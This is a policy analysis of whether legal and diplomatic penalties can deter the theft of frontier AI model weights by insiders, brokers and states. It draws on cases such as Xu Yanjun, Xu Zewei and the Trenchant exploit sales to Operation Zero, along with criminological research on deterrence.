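No known case shows how Russia would treat someone who stole a frontier model, so we have to infer it from how Russia has treated other criminals. Much of that record suggests the thief would be welcome. Conti's leaders seem to have stayed safe partly because they had information the intelligence services wanted, and the weights of a leading American model would surely be worth more than anything in their chats. In the deterrence model, the state's favour would make a prison sentence less likely to reach the thief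 and would raise the expected gain.

American pressure could instead lead Russia to prosecute the thief. Russia moved against Cryptex and REvil when the West was pressing hard, and Washington would probably press harder over a stolen frontier model than over a money launderer. The thief also has less bargaining power than he seems to, because weights can be copied. Once the security services have their own copy, they can keep the model without him and would lose little by handing him over to a Russian court. A hacker who can break into the company again, or who knows how to run and improve the model, has more to offer, but he might not like working for the state. One forum user predicted that hackers recruited by the Russian state would work "in a golden cage with a collar".

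The risk to a thief in Russia would depend largely on how he used the stolen model. If he quietly passed it to Russian intelligence, the company might never find out, and Russia would have good reason to protect him. If he publicly demanded a ransom, he would create a diplomatic problem for the people protecting him, and they might decide that arresting him was the easiest way to solve it.

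## What does a state risk?

If a hacker in Russia gives a stolen AI model to the country's intelligence services, the company he stole it from can do little to the Russian state. American courts won't hear the lawsuit, no treaty clearly bans spying, and the officers involved can avoid arrest by staying home. A state can still lose agents, trade and hacking methods that took years to develop. How much it loses depends largely on how much harm the victim's government will accept to itself when it retaliates.

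### Why hacking victims can't sue a foreign government

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states immune from lawsuits in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. Two exceptions might seem to cover the theft of an AI model: one for a state's commercial activities, and one for injuries and loss of property that a state wrongfully causes in the United States.

Hacking victims have tried both of these exceptions to state immunity without success. In *Doe v. Ethiopia*, an American living in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware that recorded his emails and Skype calls. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against him in 2017. It held that the exception for injuries applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly run the operation from abroad. Almost any state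 that hacks an American AI company from its own territory would have the same defence.

The appeals court that covers California, where several frontier developers are based, ruled similarly in *Broidy v. Qatar* (2020). Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, accused Qatar of hacking his emails and passing them to journalists, and claimed that the stolen material included trade secrets. The judges didn't regard the hacking as commercial, because under the Act a state's conduct matters rather than its motive, and private firms don't spy in ordinary trade. A state that stole a model for profit would therefore probably still be immune. A state-owned company that sold access to the model would have a weaker claim to immunity, because selling is commercial.

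Congress could change this, but it did not pass a bill, first introduced in 2019, to add an exception for cyberattacks. One reason for caution is that other countries could then open their own courts to lawsuits over American hacking.

Even a victim who won a lawsuit against a state might never get paid. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China had refused to take part in the case and rejected the judgment. US law also protects much foreign state property in the country from seizure, including embassies and most central bank reserves.

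A state's immunity doesn't always cover the companies and people who work for it. Prosecutors charged Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, over trade secrets stolen from the chemical company DuPont, and an appeals court refused it immunity in 2025. Prosecutors can also charge intelligence officers. An officer who travels without diplomatic status can stand trial, but the host country can only expel one who works at an embassy under diplomatic cover.

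### Does spying break international law?

Nearly every country punishes foreigners who spy on it and sends its own spies abroad, so governments have had little interest in a treaty against espionage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out may be. If a state's hackers wrecked a data centre while copying a model's weights, the operation would probably be unlawful. Copying the weights without damaging anything is much less clearly so. France regards an intrusion into its computer systems as a breach of its sovereignty, but Britain has doubted that international law has a separate rule against such breaches.

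This affects what a victim's government may do in response. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, and a government may use them only against a state that has broken international law. If the theft broke no rule, the victim is limited to retorsion. The victim's government also can't take the thieving state to the International Court of Justice without that state's consent.

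The United States has long argued that spying for national security is acceptable, while stealing secrets to help companies compete is not. China accepted a version of this distinction in a 2015 pledge. The distinction is hard to apply to frontier models, because the same weights can be used to write software for a business and to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A state that stole a model could plausibly claim a national security motive.

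### The intelligence officer arrested in Belgium

Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director at China's Ministry of State Security, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how he spent years pursuing aviation technology. His targets included a GE Aviation engine fan that no other company had managed to copy.

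In 2017 a GE engineer accepted an invitation to give a talk at a Chinese university, where he met Xu. After the trip, the FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence. When Xu asked for design information, GE supplied a two-page document with a warning that it was proprietary. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. On April 1, 2018, Xu travelled to Belgium with cash and photographs of the engineer, and police arrested him there.

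A jury in Cincinnati convicted a Chinese government intelligence officer in November 2021 of attempted economic espionage and three related crimes. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence, according to The Highland County Press' *Court of Appeals affirms conviction, prison sentence for Chinese government intelligence officer*.

Xu seems to have served only a third of his sentence. In November 2024 China released three Americans it had imprisoned, and Fortune (2024) reported that China said four people, whom it did not identify, had been returned from the United States. VOA's *Who were the prisoners in US-China swap?* cites an NBC report, based on unnamed American officials, that the four included Xu and Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago whom Xu had directed as an agent. Neither government had confirmed this, but American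 prison records listed Xu as no longer in custody, so the report is probably right.

China lost the services of an officer and an agent for several years, and the case exposed how the ministry worked. Witnesses and documents at the trial showed that Xu's colleagues copied the contents of visiting engineers' computers in their hotel rooms while their hosts took them out to dinner. Xu had also got an insider to plant malicious software on the laptop of a French engine maker's employee. Any company whose engineers travel to China, including an AI developer, could use this information to protect itself.

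But China got its people back by releasing prisoners it held, which no company or ordinary criminal can do. Peter Humphrey, a former detainee in China, told VOA that the exchange was a "capitulation to hostage diplomacy" and could encourage Beijing to detain more Americans. If a state expects to recover its officers this way, a 20-year sentence is a much weaker deterrent than it seems.

### The contractor arrested on holiday

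Xu Zewei is an alleged contract hacker for the same ministry. American prosecutors accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research from universities in 2020 and of taking part in HAFNIUM, a hacking campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, the campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

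The indictment describes close supervision. On February 19, 2020, Xu allegedly told an officer of the ministry's Shanghai bureau that he had got into a Texas university's network. Three days later, the officer told him which virologists' and immunologists' mailboxes to open.

Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025. Prosecutors announced the charges only that month, so he may not have known that travelling was dangerous. An Italian court approved his extradition in April 2026, and the final decision went to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). He reached the United States on April 25.

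*Taglia da 10 milioni su Zhang Yu* (Fadda, 2026) reported in October that Xu had pleaded not guilty and claimed that investigators had confused him with someone of the same name. His case in Houston was still pending. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, remains free, and the State Department is offering up to $10 million for information that helps find or arrest him.

Even a conviction would mainly hurt Xu. The ministry would lose one contractor out of many, and prosecutors have already published their account of how its officers directed him. The case may hurt the ministry more by making recruitment harder, since other hackers now know that working for it could mean giving up foreign holidays. The ministry could compensate by paying them more, a small expense for a state.

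Arrests of this kind remain uncommon. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called Xu's extradition rare amid a marked increase in Chinese hacking against the United States. *Iranian national extradited to US over alleged $3.4 billion state-backed hacking campaign* (Uko, 2026) also describes that extradition as a rare win for law enforcement. The man is accused of helping to steal 31 terabytes of data from more than 300 universities.

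### What a state can lose without going to court

A state can lose its hacking methods even if no one punishes it. After Microsoft disclosed the HAFNIUM campaign in March 2021, Microsoft and other companies released fixes and detection tools. Hundreds of the hackers' back doors remained at the end of the month, so in April the Justice Department got a court's permission to remove them. China had already lost much of its access by July, when the United States and its allies first formally blamed its Ministry of State Security.

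Defenders can also expose a method that many operations share. In April 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries warned that Chinese hackers now disguise their attacks with large networks of hijacked household devices. But a state loses its methods only if someone notices the intrusion, and a state that has already copied a model's weights may not mind losing the route it used.

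Governments usually aim sanctions at the companies and people who hack for a state. On January 17, 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over Salt Typhoon, a huge hacking campaign against telecommunications networks, and a Shanghai hacker over a break-in at the Treasury itself (US Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). Sanctioning an intelligence agency directly, as the United States did to two Russian agencies in 2016, sends a stronger diplomatic signal. But an agency like China's Ministry of State Security is unlikely to keep much money in American banks, so in practice sanctions would affect it by scaring off its suppliers.

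Expulsions remove intelligence officers who work under diplomatic cover. These officers may recruit and run insiders, so expelling them could do more to protect an AI company against insiders than against remote hacking. The expelled officers' country normally responds in kind. When the United States closed China's consulate in Houston in July 2020, saying it wanted to protect American intellectual property, China closed the American consulate in Chengdu.

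Tighter export controls on chips would probably hurt a state that stole a frontier model more than any other penalty, because it would need a lot of computing power to run the model for many users. But the US has little left to withhold from China, since it already restricts China's access to the best chips. It has relaxed its policy on Nvidia's less advanced H200, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported in May 2026 that none had shipped, because Beijing was restricting purchases. Threatening to cut off the H200 would therefore hardly deter China.

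Other countries may also trust a state less if it is caught stealing. In March 2026 the EU froze the assets of two Chinese hacking contractors, Integrity Technology Group and Anxun, and banned two of Anxun's founders from travelling to the EU (Insurance Journal, 2026). The US had sanctioned Integrity 14 months earlier. Every member state must agree to EU sanctions, which helps explain the delay but also means that China had not persuaded any of them to block the measure. A close American ally caught stealing a model would have more to lose, since it might depend on the US for intelligence and military equipment as well as chips.

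### Did the US shelve sanctions over Salt Typhoon?

The Salt Typhoon hackers may have obtained phone data on nearly every American, according to CSIS. On December 3, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had put on hold plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) over the campaign, to avoid endangering a trade truce with China. The newspaper relied on current and former officials, according to Firstpost.

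Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The Treasury declined to comment for Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). A US official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". That statement did not deny the report. CSIS later described the pause as fact, but it gave the same reason as the newspaper and may have relied on the newspaper's report.

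Some separate evidence suggests that trade was holding officials back. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* cites four people who said the administration had shelved other measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American business, before a planned meeting between the two presidents. In June 2026 the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

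Even so, the US did not stop punishing people and companies linked to Chinese hacking and theft:

| Date | US action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sanctions | Integrity Technology Group, the Sichuan company and the Shanghai hacker |
| March 2025 | Sanctions | Another Shanghai hacker and his company |
| December 2025 | Sanctions reportedly put on hold | The MSS |
| April 2026 | Extradition from Italy | Xu Zewei |
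| October 2026 | Reward of up to $10 million | Zhang Yu |
| October 2026 | Trade secret sanctions | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities |

The Financial Times report is therefore probably accurate, but the truce did not protect everyone. The administration seems to have spared the ministry while pursuing hackers, contractors and a start-up's investor, all of whom it could punish with less risk of upsetting the trade talks.

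Matt Pearl, an expert at CSIS, told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations. Governments may also hold back because they do not want to reveal how they identified the hackers, or because they need allies to agree first.

The reluctance that has kept reach low for the firms accused of distillation therefore also protects states. Suppose the US could always impose a particular sanction on a state, but did so after only one in five proven thefts. The sanction's reach would be 20 percent, the same as that of a prison sentence for a hacker whom the police had a one-in-five chance of catching.

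### Retaliation, and the spying that accusers do

China has built up its own system of sanctions. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts 113 additions in 2024 to China's list under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, up from seven the year before. In 2025, China made 39 additions to that list, 76 to a list of "unreliable entities" and 82 to an export-control list.

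WilmerHale, a law firm, considers the effect of such sanctions largely symbolic. China has mostly listed defence companies that don't do business there and individuals with no assets there to freeze. One target, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, called his listing a "Christmas gift". So the lists themselves don't explain why Washington hesitates. They would frighten American companies much more if China used them against firms with large sales or factories in the country. Even being investigated for possible listing can disrupt a company's business. China also has stronger measures available, such as cutting off rare earths.

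States that accuse others of spying have a further problem, because they spy too. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks on China. "You know, what they do, we do too," Trump said. CSIS called this a notable concession for a sitting president. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked had already shown that the NSA broke into Huawei's servers.

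The US has replied that its agencies don't pass stolen secrets to American companies. That distinction matters when the complaint is about the theft of engine fan technology. It is less persuasive for AI, because the US government would presumably want to know what a Chinese frontier model could do, and might well try to steal one to find out. If it did, it would find it harder to persuade other countries to support sanctions for the same act.

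### Are states beyond deterrence?

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that threats of punishment are the wrong way to prevent cyber intrusions. Computer networks constantly connect rivals, and a state can gain a great deal through many intrusions that are each too small to justify a serious response. In their view, defenders have to keep disrupting attackers' operations instead of waiting and threatening to retaliate. Their argument fits the theft of AI secrets fairly well, since a state could collect code and conversations for years without doing anything that looked like an attack.

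Governments have rarely tried severe punishment, which is a problem for their argument. China kept hacking while the US charged a few of its hackers and sanctioned some small companies, but we can infer little from that about what China would do if it expected to lose something it badly needed. Stealing the weights of a leading model might also be serious enough to provoke a response that smaller thefts never did.

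John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division under President Obama, defended charges and sanctions in *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016) as parts of a wider campaign that also includes diplomacy and technical defence. An indictment can give other governments evidence to act on, and each new case makes travel riskier for the people a state relies on. Brett Leatherman of the FBI made the same argument after Xu Zewei's extradition, warning that other contractors "face the same risk". The sanctions on Integrity give this view some support, because they began in the United States and later spread to 27 European countries.

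In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that a run of indictments had not reduced Chinese theft, and that charging people who will never face trial can make the US look weak. The increase in hacking that FDD describes strengthens their case but doesn't prove it, because there might have been even more hacking without the charges. But the consequences fall mainly on individuals and contractors, and a ministry that can replace them has little reason to stop.

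Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that even without the threat of punishment, a state may hold back because an attack would damage an economy it depends on, or because breaking an accepted norm would hurt its reputation. On this view, China risks more than North Korea, which has little foreign trade left to lose.

Economic ties deter a state from stealing a model less than they deter it from attacking a power grid or a bank. A blackout in California would hurt China's own customers, but copying weights leaves the victim's economy running and gives the thief something useful. Economic ties also discourage the victim from retaliating, as they apparently did after Salt Typhoon. The risk to a state's reputation is a weak deterrent too while governments disagree about whether the theft breaks any rule and the accusing country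 admits to doing much the same.

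## Who is punished when insiders, brokers and states work together?

A state or company that wants a secret (the sponsor) often gets someone else (the agent) to steal it. For example, an employee copies the files, a broker buys them, and an intelligence service may end up using them. When investigators uncover such a chain, the agent usually gets the heaviest penalty, because the police can arrest an agent who lives in the victim's country.

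### The executive who sold to Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's electronic spying agency, was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells the United States and its closest allies exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a phone or computer. Like model weights, exploits are files that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original.

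In April 2022 Williams set up an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) uses court documents to describe the sales. He sold at least eight tools. The first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, and a later one was for $2 million. Williams had access to the network where Trenchant kept its code, which had no connection to the internet. He copied the files to a portable drive, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

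In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. It began an internal investigation and put Williams, who became general manager that month, in charge. The company later fired one of his subordinates, who denies leaking anything. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while this man was blamed.

In June 2025 Williams sold another tool for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. He met with its agents days later. In August they confronted him with their evidence, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft on October 29, 2025. On February 24, 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day reported that he also has to pay $11.3 million in restitution and will probably be deported to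 Australia after his release.

Williams's sentence is more than seven times as long as Linwei Ding's for the same offence. The size of the loss probably explains much of the difference. Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million, a figure that seems to come from his own estimate to the FBI. Under the sentencing guidelines, a loss of that size gives a range of 78 to 97 months before any other adjustment. Ding's lawyers could argue that Google had lost nothing. The judge in Williams's case also said that stealing such tools "necessarily implicates national security".

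Williams pleaded guilty to a lesser crime than economic espionage, so prosecutors did not need to prove that he meant to help Russia. His lawyer argued that they had no evidence he "knew or intended" that Operation Zero would resell the tools to any government. A similar gap in the evidence undid Ding's economic espionage convictions.

### What happened to the broker and its customers

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under PAIPA, the trade secret sanctions law. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) froze any property they had under US jurisdiction. It also marked them as a "secondary sanctions risk", which warns that foreign banks and companies that deal with them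 could be sanctioned too.

Zelenyuk lives in St Petersburg and is unlikely to go to prison while he stays there, but the sanctions may still inconvenience him. According to King & Spalding, the State Department thought he had set up the Emirates company partly to get around American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If so, he valued access to foreign banks, and the new sanctions make the company much less useful for getting it. But he paid Williams in cryptocurrency, and there is no public evidence of how much business Operation Zero has lost.

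Much less is known about the people who ended up with the tools. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the Treasury said Operation Zero had sold them to "at least one unauthorized user", but did not identify the user. After Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, he sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

Some of Trenchant's work may have spread more widely. In 2025 Google's researchers found three groups using Coruna, a kit of 23 components for hacking iPhones: a surveillance company's customer, a suspected Russian espionage group attacking Ukrainians, and a group of Chinese criminals who wanted money. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*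 (2026) suggests that the kit got out through the Trenchant employee who sold to Russia. That is plausible but unproven, and Google called it "unclear" how the kit had spread, according to CSO Online's *Coruna iOS exploit kit moved from spy tool to mass criminal campaign* (2026).

The known penalties get lighter with distance from Williams:

| Who | Part in the chain | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|
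| Peter Williams | Stole and sold at least eight tools | 87 months in prison, $11.3 million in restitution |
| Operation Zero and its owner | Bought and resold them | Sanctions |
| The Emirates affiliate | Did business for the owner abroad | Sanctions |
| At least one unidentified buyer | Bought them from Operation Zero | None announced |

### Two agents in America and a contractor in China

Liren Lai and Yuance Chen worked for China's Ministry of State Security from at least 2021. Lai recruited Chen and at first passed on the ministry's instructions, but Chen later got them directly from its officers. In January 2022, while both men were in China, they arranged for people in California to leave a backpack containing about $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre as payment for national security information. Chen also gathered information about American military bases, and the two men helped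 the ministry look for recruits in the armed forces. On October 30, 2026, a judge sentenced each of them to 30 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People's Republic* (2026).

Their crime was acting as agents of a foreign government without notifying the US Attorney General. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant worked under that government's direction or control, but they don't have to show that anyone stole a secret or what it was worth. The charge could suit someone who recruits or pays an AI company's staff for a foreign intelligence service without taking any files themselves. It would have been little use against Ding, because no Chinese official is known to have directed him.

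The hackers at i-Soon, a Chinese contractor also known as Anxun, took much less risk. In March 2025 American prosecutors indicted eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. The indictment alleges that i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries, charging between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes it chose its own victims and then tried to sell the stolen data to the ministries.

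All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. None appears to have been arrested since. The US offered a reward of up to $10 million, and the EU sanctioned i-Soon a year later, but the company's staff can avoid an American prison by staying in China.

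The ministries allegedly used contractors to hide their part in the hacking. An FBI notice published by IC3 (2025), the bureau's internet crime centre, calls this "plausible deniability". In the deterrence model, a contractor lowers *p* for the sponsor, because investigators may identify the hacker but not be able to show who gave the order.

### How the agent's risk becomes the sponsor's cost

A sponsor who uses an agent avoids most of the legal risk but has to find someone willing to take it. The least that a well-informed agent would accept is roughly

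> *W* = *c* + *E*

Here *c* is what the agent wants for the work itself, and *E* is the agent's own expected cost of getting caught, calculated as in the deterrence model. The sponsor has to pay *W*, which becomes part of *K*, the cost of running the operation. By raising *E*, a government can therefore make theft more expensive for a sponsor it cannot punish.

Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million in future earnings if convicted, would pay another $3 million to avoid prison, and sees a 20 percent chance of being convicted and imprisoned. The engineer would want at least $1.6 million to cover the risk. If better monitoring doubled the chance to 40 percent, that minimum would rise to $3.2 million. A start-up the size of Ding's, worth perhaps $4.3 million, could hardly afford that, but the increase would matter little to a state that wanted a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

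A state may have more trouble finding a willing agent than paying one. Each person it approaches could accept, refuse quietly or report the approach. In an invented example, 5 in 100 people would accept and 10 in 100 would report it. If the state keeps asking until someone does either, its chance of getting an acceptance before a report is 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. If harsher penalties cut the number who would accept to 2 in 100, the chance falls to 2/(2 + 10), or one in six. A penalty can therefore protect a secret even when the sponsor has unlimited money. A report can also expose the sponsor's own people, because the FBI can take over the correspondence, as it did to catch Xu Yanjun in Belgium.

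The prices in these cases only loosely fit the idea that people who take more risk are paid more. The i-Soon hackers charged little, as expected if they faced little danger at home, but breaking into an inbox is also a much smaller job than stealing an exploit. Operation Zero doesn't seem to have paid Williams extra for his risk. The $2 million in his largest contract matched a price the broker had advertised to anyone with a suitable exploit, and the broker may not have known that "John Taylor" was an insider.

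Operation Zero also protected itself by paying in stages. It made the first payment after checking that a tool worked, and further payments for as long as the tool kept working. The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, but court documents confirm only about $1.3 million in payments. An agent who is arrested may never get the later payments, so a careful agent would ask for more money at the start.

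### Agents who don't weigh the risk

Williams was not careful. Prosecutors said he earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it, so he gave up a very well-paid career for a smaller sum. His lawyer and family described depression and money troubles. He was still selling tools during the FBI's investigation, so he must have thought he was unlikely to get caught, or avoided thinking about it. The threat of a long prison sentence does little to raise the payment that an insider like that would demand.

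A sponsor can also recruit people whom the formula doesn't describe. Someone with parents in the sponsor's country may steal because an intelligence officer has threatened the parents. Longer prison sentences would not remove that threat, and might make the thief more afraid to tell anyone. An employer could do more good by assuring staff that if they report such pressure early, they will get help instead of losing their jobs. Someone who steals out of conviction may want no money and accept prison as part of the cause.

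Other agents don't know who they are working for. An engineer who thinks he is advising a market research firm may see no legal risk in answering a few technical questions, so he charges an ordinary consulting fee. Williams could hardly have been fooled like this, because he knew his buyer was Russian and Operation Zero had said publicly that it was looking for exploits for a "non-NATO country".

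A sponsor can also offer the agent a way out. If an engineer believes he will have a job and a home in a country that won't extradite him, the threat of prison barely deters him, and he will want almost no extra pay for the risk. But he has to trust the sponsor to keep its promise once it has the files, and he has to leave in time, which Ding failed to do. A prisoner exchange is a second way out, though an agent can't count on one. Xu's agent in Chicago apparently went home in such an exchange.

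If agents become too expensive or too hard to find, the sponsor can hack the company from abroad, using people who face about as little danger as i-Soon's staff. The cost of hacking limits what the sponsor will pay an insider. Punishing insiders therefore protects a secret best when remote hackers can't easily reach it. Trenchant's offline network probably stopped outsiders from taking the code without inside help, which made an insider like Williams more valuable.

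Conversations can be hard to steal from abroad too, at least if people leave their phones and laptops outside the room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an engineer is accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, and that OpenAI says it has evidence he planned to put others elsewhere in the building. The criminal complaint doesn't say what he meant to do with the recordings, and prosecutors have not publicly accused anyone of directing him. He has lost his job and could go to prison, while a sponsor, if he had one, has so far lost little more than the recorder.

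## Does the threat of punishment change what attackers do?

We can't tell from convictions how many people the law deters, because someone who decides not to steal for fear of prison never appears in a court record. Convicted thieves are the people whom the threat of punishment failed to deter. Peter Williams sold another of his employer's hacking tools although he knew the FBI was investigating. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files less than two years after a judge sentenced a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, to prison for the same crime.

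Researchers look at whether crime falls when the risk of punishment rises. Their results suggest that threats affect behaviour, though sometimes only for a few weeks, and that raising the chance of getting caught deters more crime than lengthening sentences. Nobody has measured how the threat of punishment affects theft of frontier AI.

### Why the chance of getting caught matters more than the sentence

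*Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), reviews the evidence on ordinary crime. Studies of changes in police numbers, or in where officers are posted, consistently find that a stronger police presence deters crime. Studies of lengthening sentences that are already long find a modest effect at most. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, summarised another of Nagin's 2013 reviews in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

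In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin refined this by arguing that the certainty of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

One explanation is that people care less about things that are further away. Suppose someone minds each year in prison 20 percent less than the year before it. If the first year counts as 1, a ten-year sentence counts as

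> 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5

and a 20-year sentence as about 4.9. Doubling the sentence raises the loss by only about 11 percent, whereas doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected cost. Delay matters too. At the same rate of discounting, a wait as long as Ding's, almost 32 months from search to sentencing, would cut the weight of any prison term by 45 percent. Waiting for a sentence is unpleasant in itself, however, which offsets some of this.

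People also often don't know the maximum sentence. If Congress raised the maximum for trade secret theft from 10 years to 20, an engineer who knew neither number would behave as before. A professional who gets caught also loses their job and reputation, whatever the judge decides.

These findings apply best to insiders, because most of the research concerns people whom the police can arrest once they identify them. "Certainty" in that research therefore combines two quantities in the deterrence model, the probability of attribution and the reach of the penalty. Better detective work raises the probability of attribution for a hacker in Russia but leaves the reach of the penalty close to zero. Police presence may also work partly through denial rather than fear of punishment, since a burglary is more likely to fail with an officer standing outside.

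### Do penalties stop employees from misusing computers?

Many researchers have studied whether employees follow security rules more closely when they expect to be punished for breaking them. They usually ask staff how likely they are to get caught and how severe the penalty would be, and then whether they follow the rules or what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

*Seeing the forest and the trees*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. Employees' attitudes, beliefs and sense of what was normal mattered more. Other meta-analyses disagree about the size of the effect, which ranges from unremarkable to moderate. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of misuse. The threat of punishment seems to work better against malicious acts than against carelessness, presumably because someone who forgets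 to lock a screen hasn't weighed the risks.

Survey results conflict on whether the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. *Do it OR ELSE !*, a study of an organisation with a strong security programme, found that employees who expected severe penalties were more inclined to follow the rules, while how likely they thought punishment was made no significant difference. Perhaps nearly everyone there expected to get caught, leaving too little variation for the survey to detect an effect. Surveys elsewhere have found the reverse.

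Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory directly, because these may show where the theory applies. For example, a penalty can't deter an employee who doesn't know the rule exists.

This evidence is a weak guide to the theft of AI secrets. Few people would admit in a survey that they might steal from their employer, and employees who like following rules may also be the ones who believe the rules are enforced. The rules studied often cover things like internet use or pirated software, which tempt employees much less than a secret worth millions would tempt an engineer. Some evidence also suggests that employees who are good with computers, like most staff at an AI company, are harder to deter, possibly because they trust themselves to avoid detection.

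### What happened when police shut down sellers of attacks

Researchers have much better measurements for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, published in 2019, counted the attacks with decoy computers that booters unknowingly used to send traffic. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. It predicts the usual number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, and then adjusts the prediction for the weeks after an event:

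> expected attacks = usual attacks × exp(β)

For an FBI operation in December 2018, β was −0.393. Since exp(−0.393) is about 0.68, there were roughly 32 percent fewer attacks than usual. The model found five significant falls:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
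| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest-lasting effect came from one of the cheapest measures. HackForums, a large hackers' forum, closed the section that advertised booters (denial-of-service attacks for hire) after the forum's owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent.

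Prison sentences had no consistent effect. The vDOS defendant got a suspended sentence, and the Mirai defendant got home confinement at a time when other events may have disrupted the market. Attacks did not fall significantly after a British court sentenced the operator of another booter to 24 months in April 2017. Collier and colleagues also cite Isak Ladegaard's finding that sales on online drug markets appeared to rise after high-profile sentences.

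From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts to dissuade young people from using booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned those searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by undermining a common belief among booter users that buying an attack is harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that the adverts deterred people in the usual sense, by making them recalculate their risks.

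The authors identified weeks with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events in the news, so some of the matches could be coincidences. They also couldn't see where the attackers lived, so they used the victims' location as a guide. Attacks on Russian targets did not fall significantly after the Webstresser arrests, and the authors connect this with Russia's approach to extradition. But attacks on British targets didn't fall significantly either.

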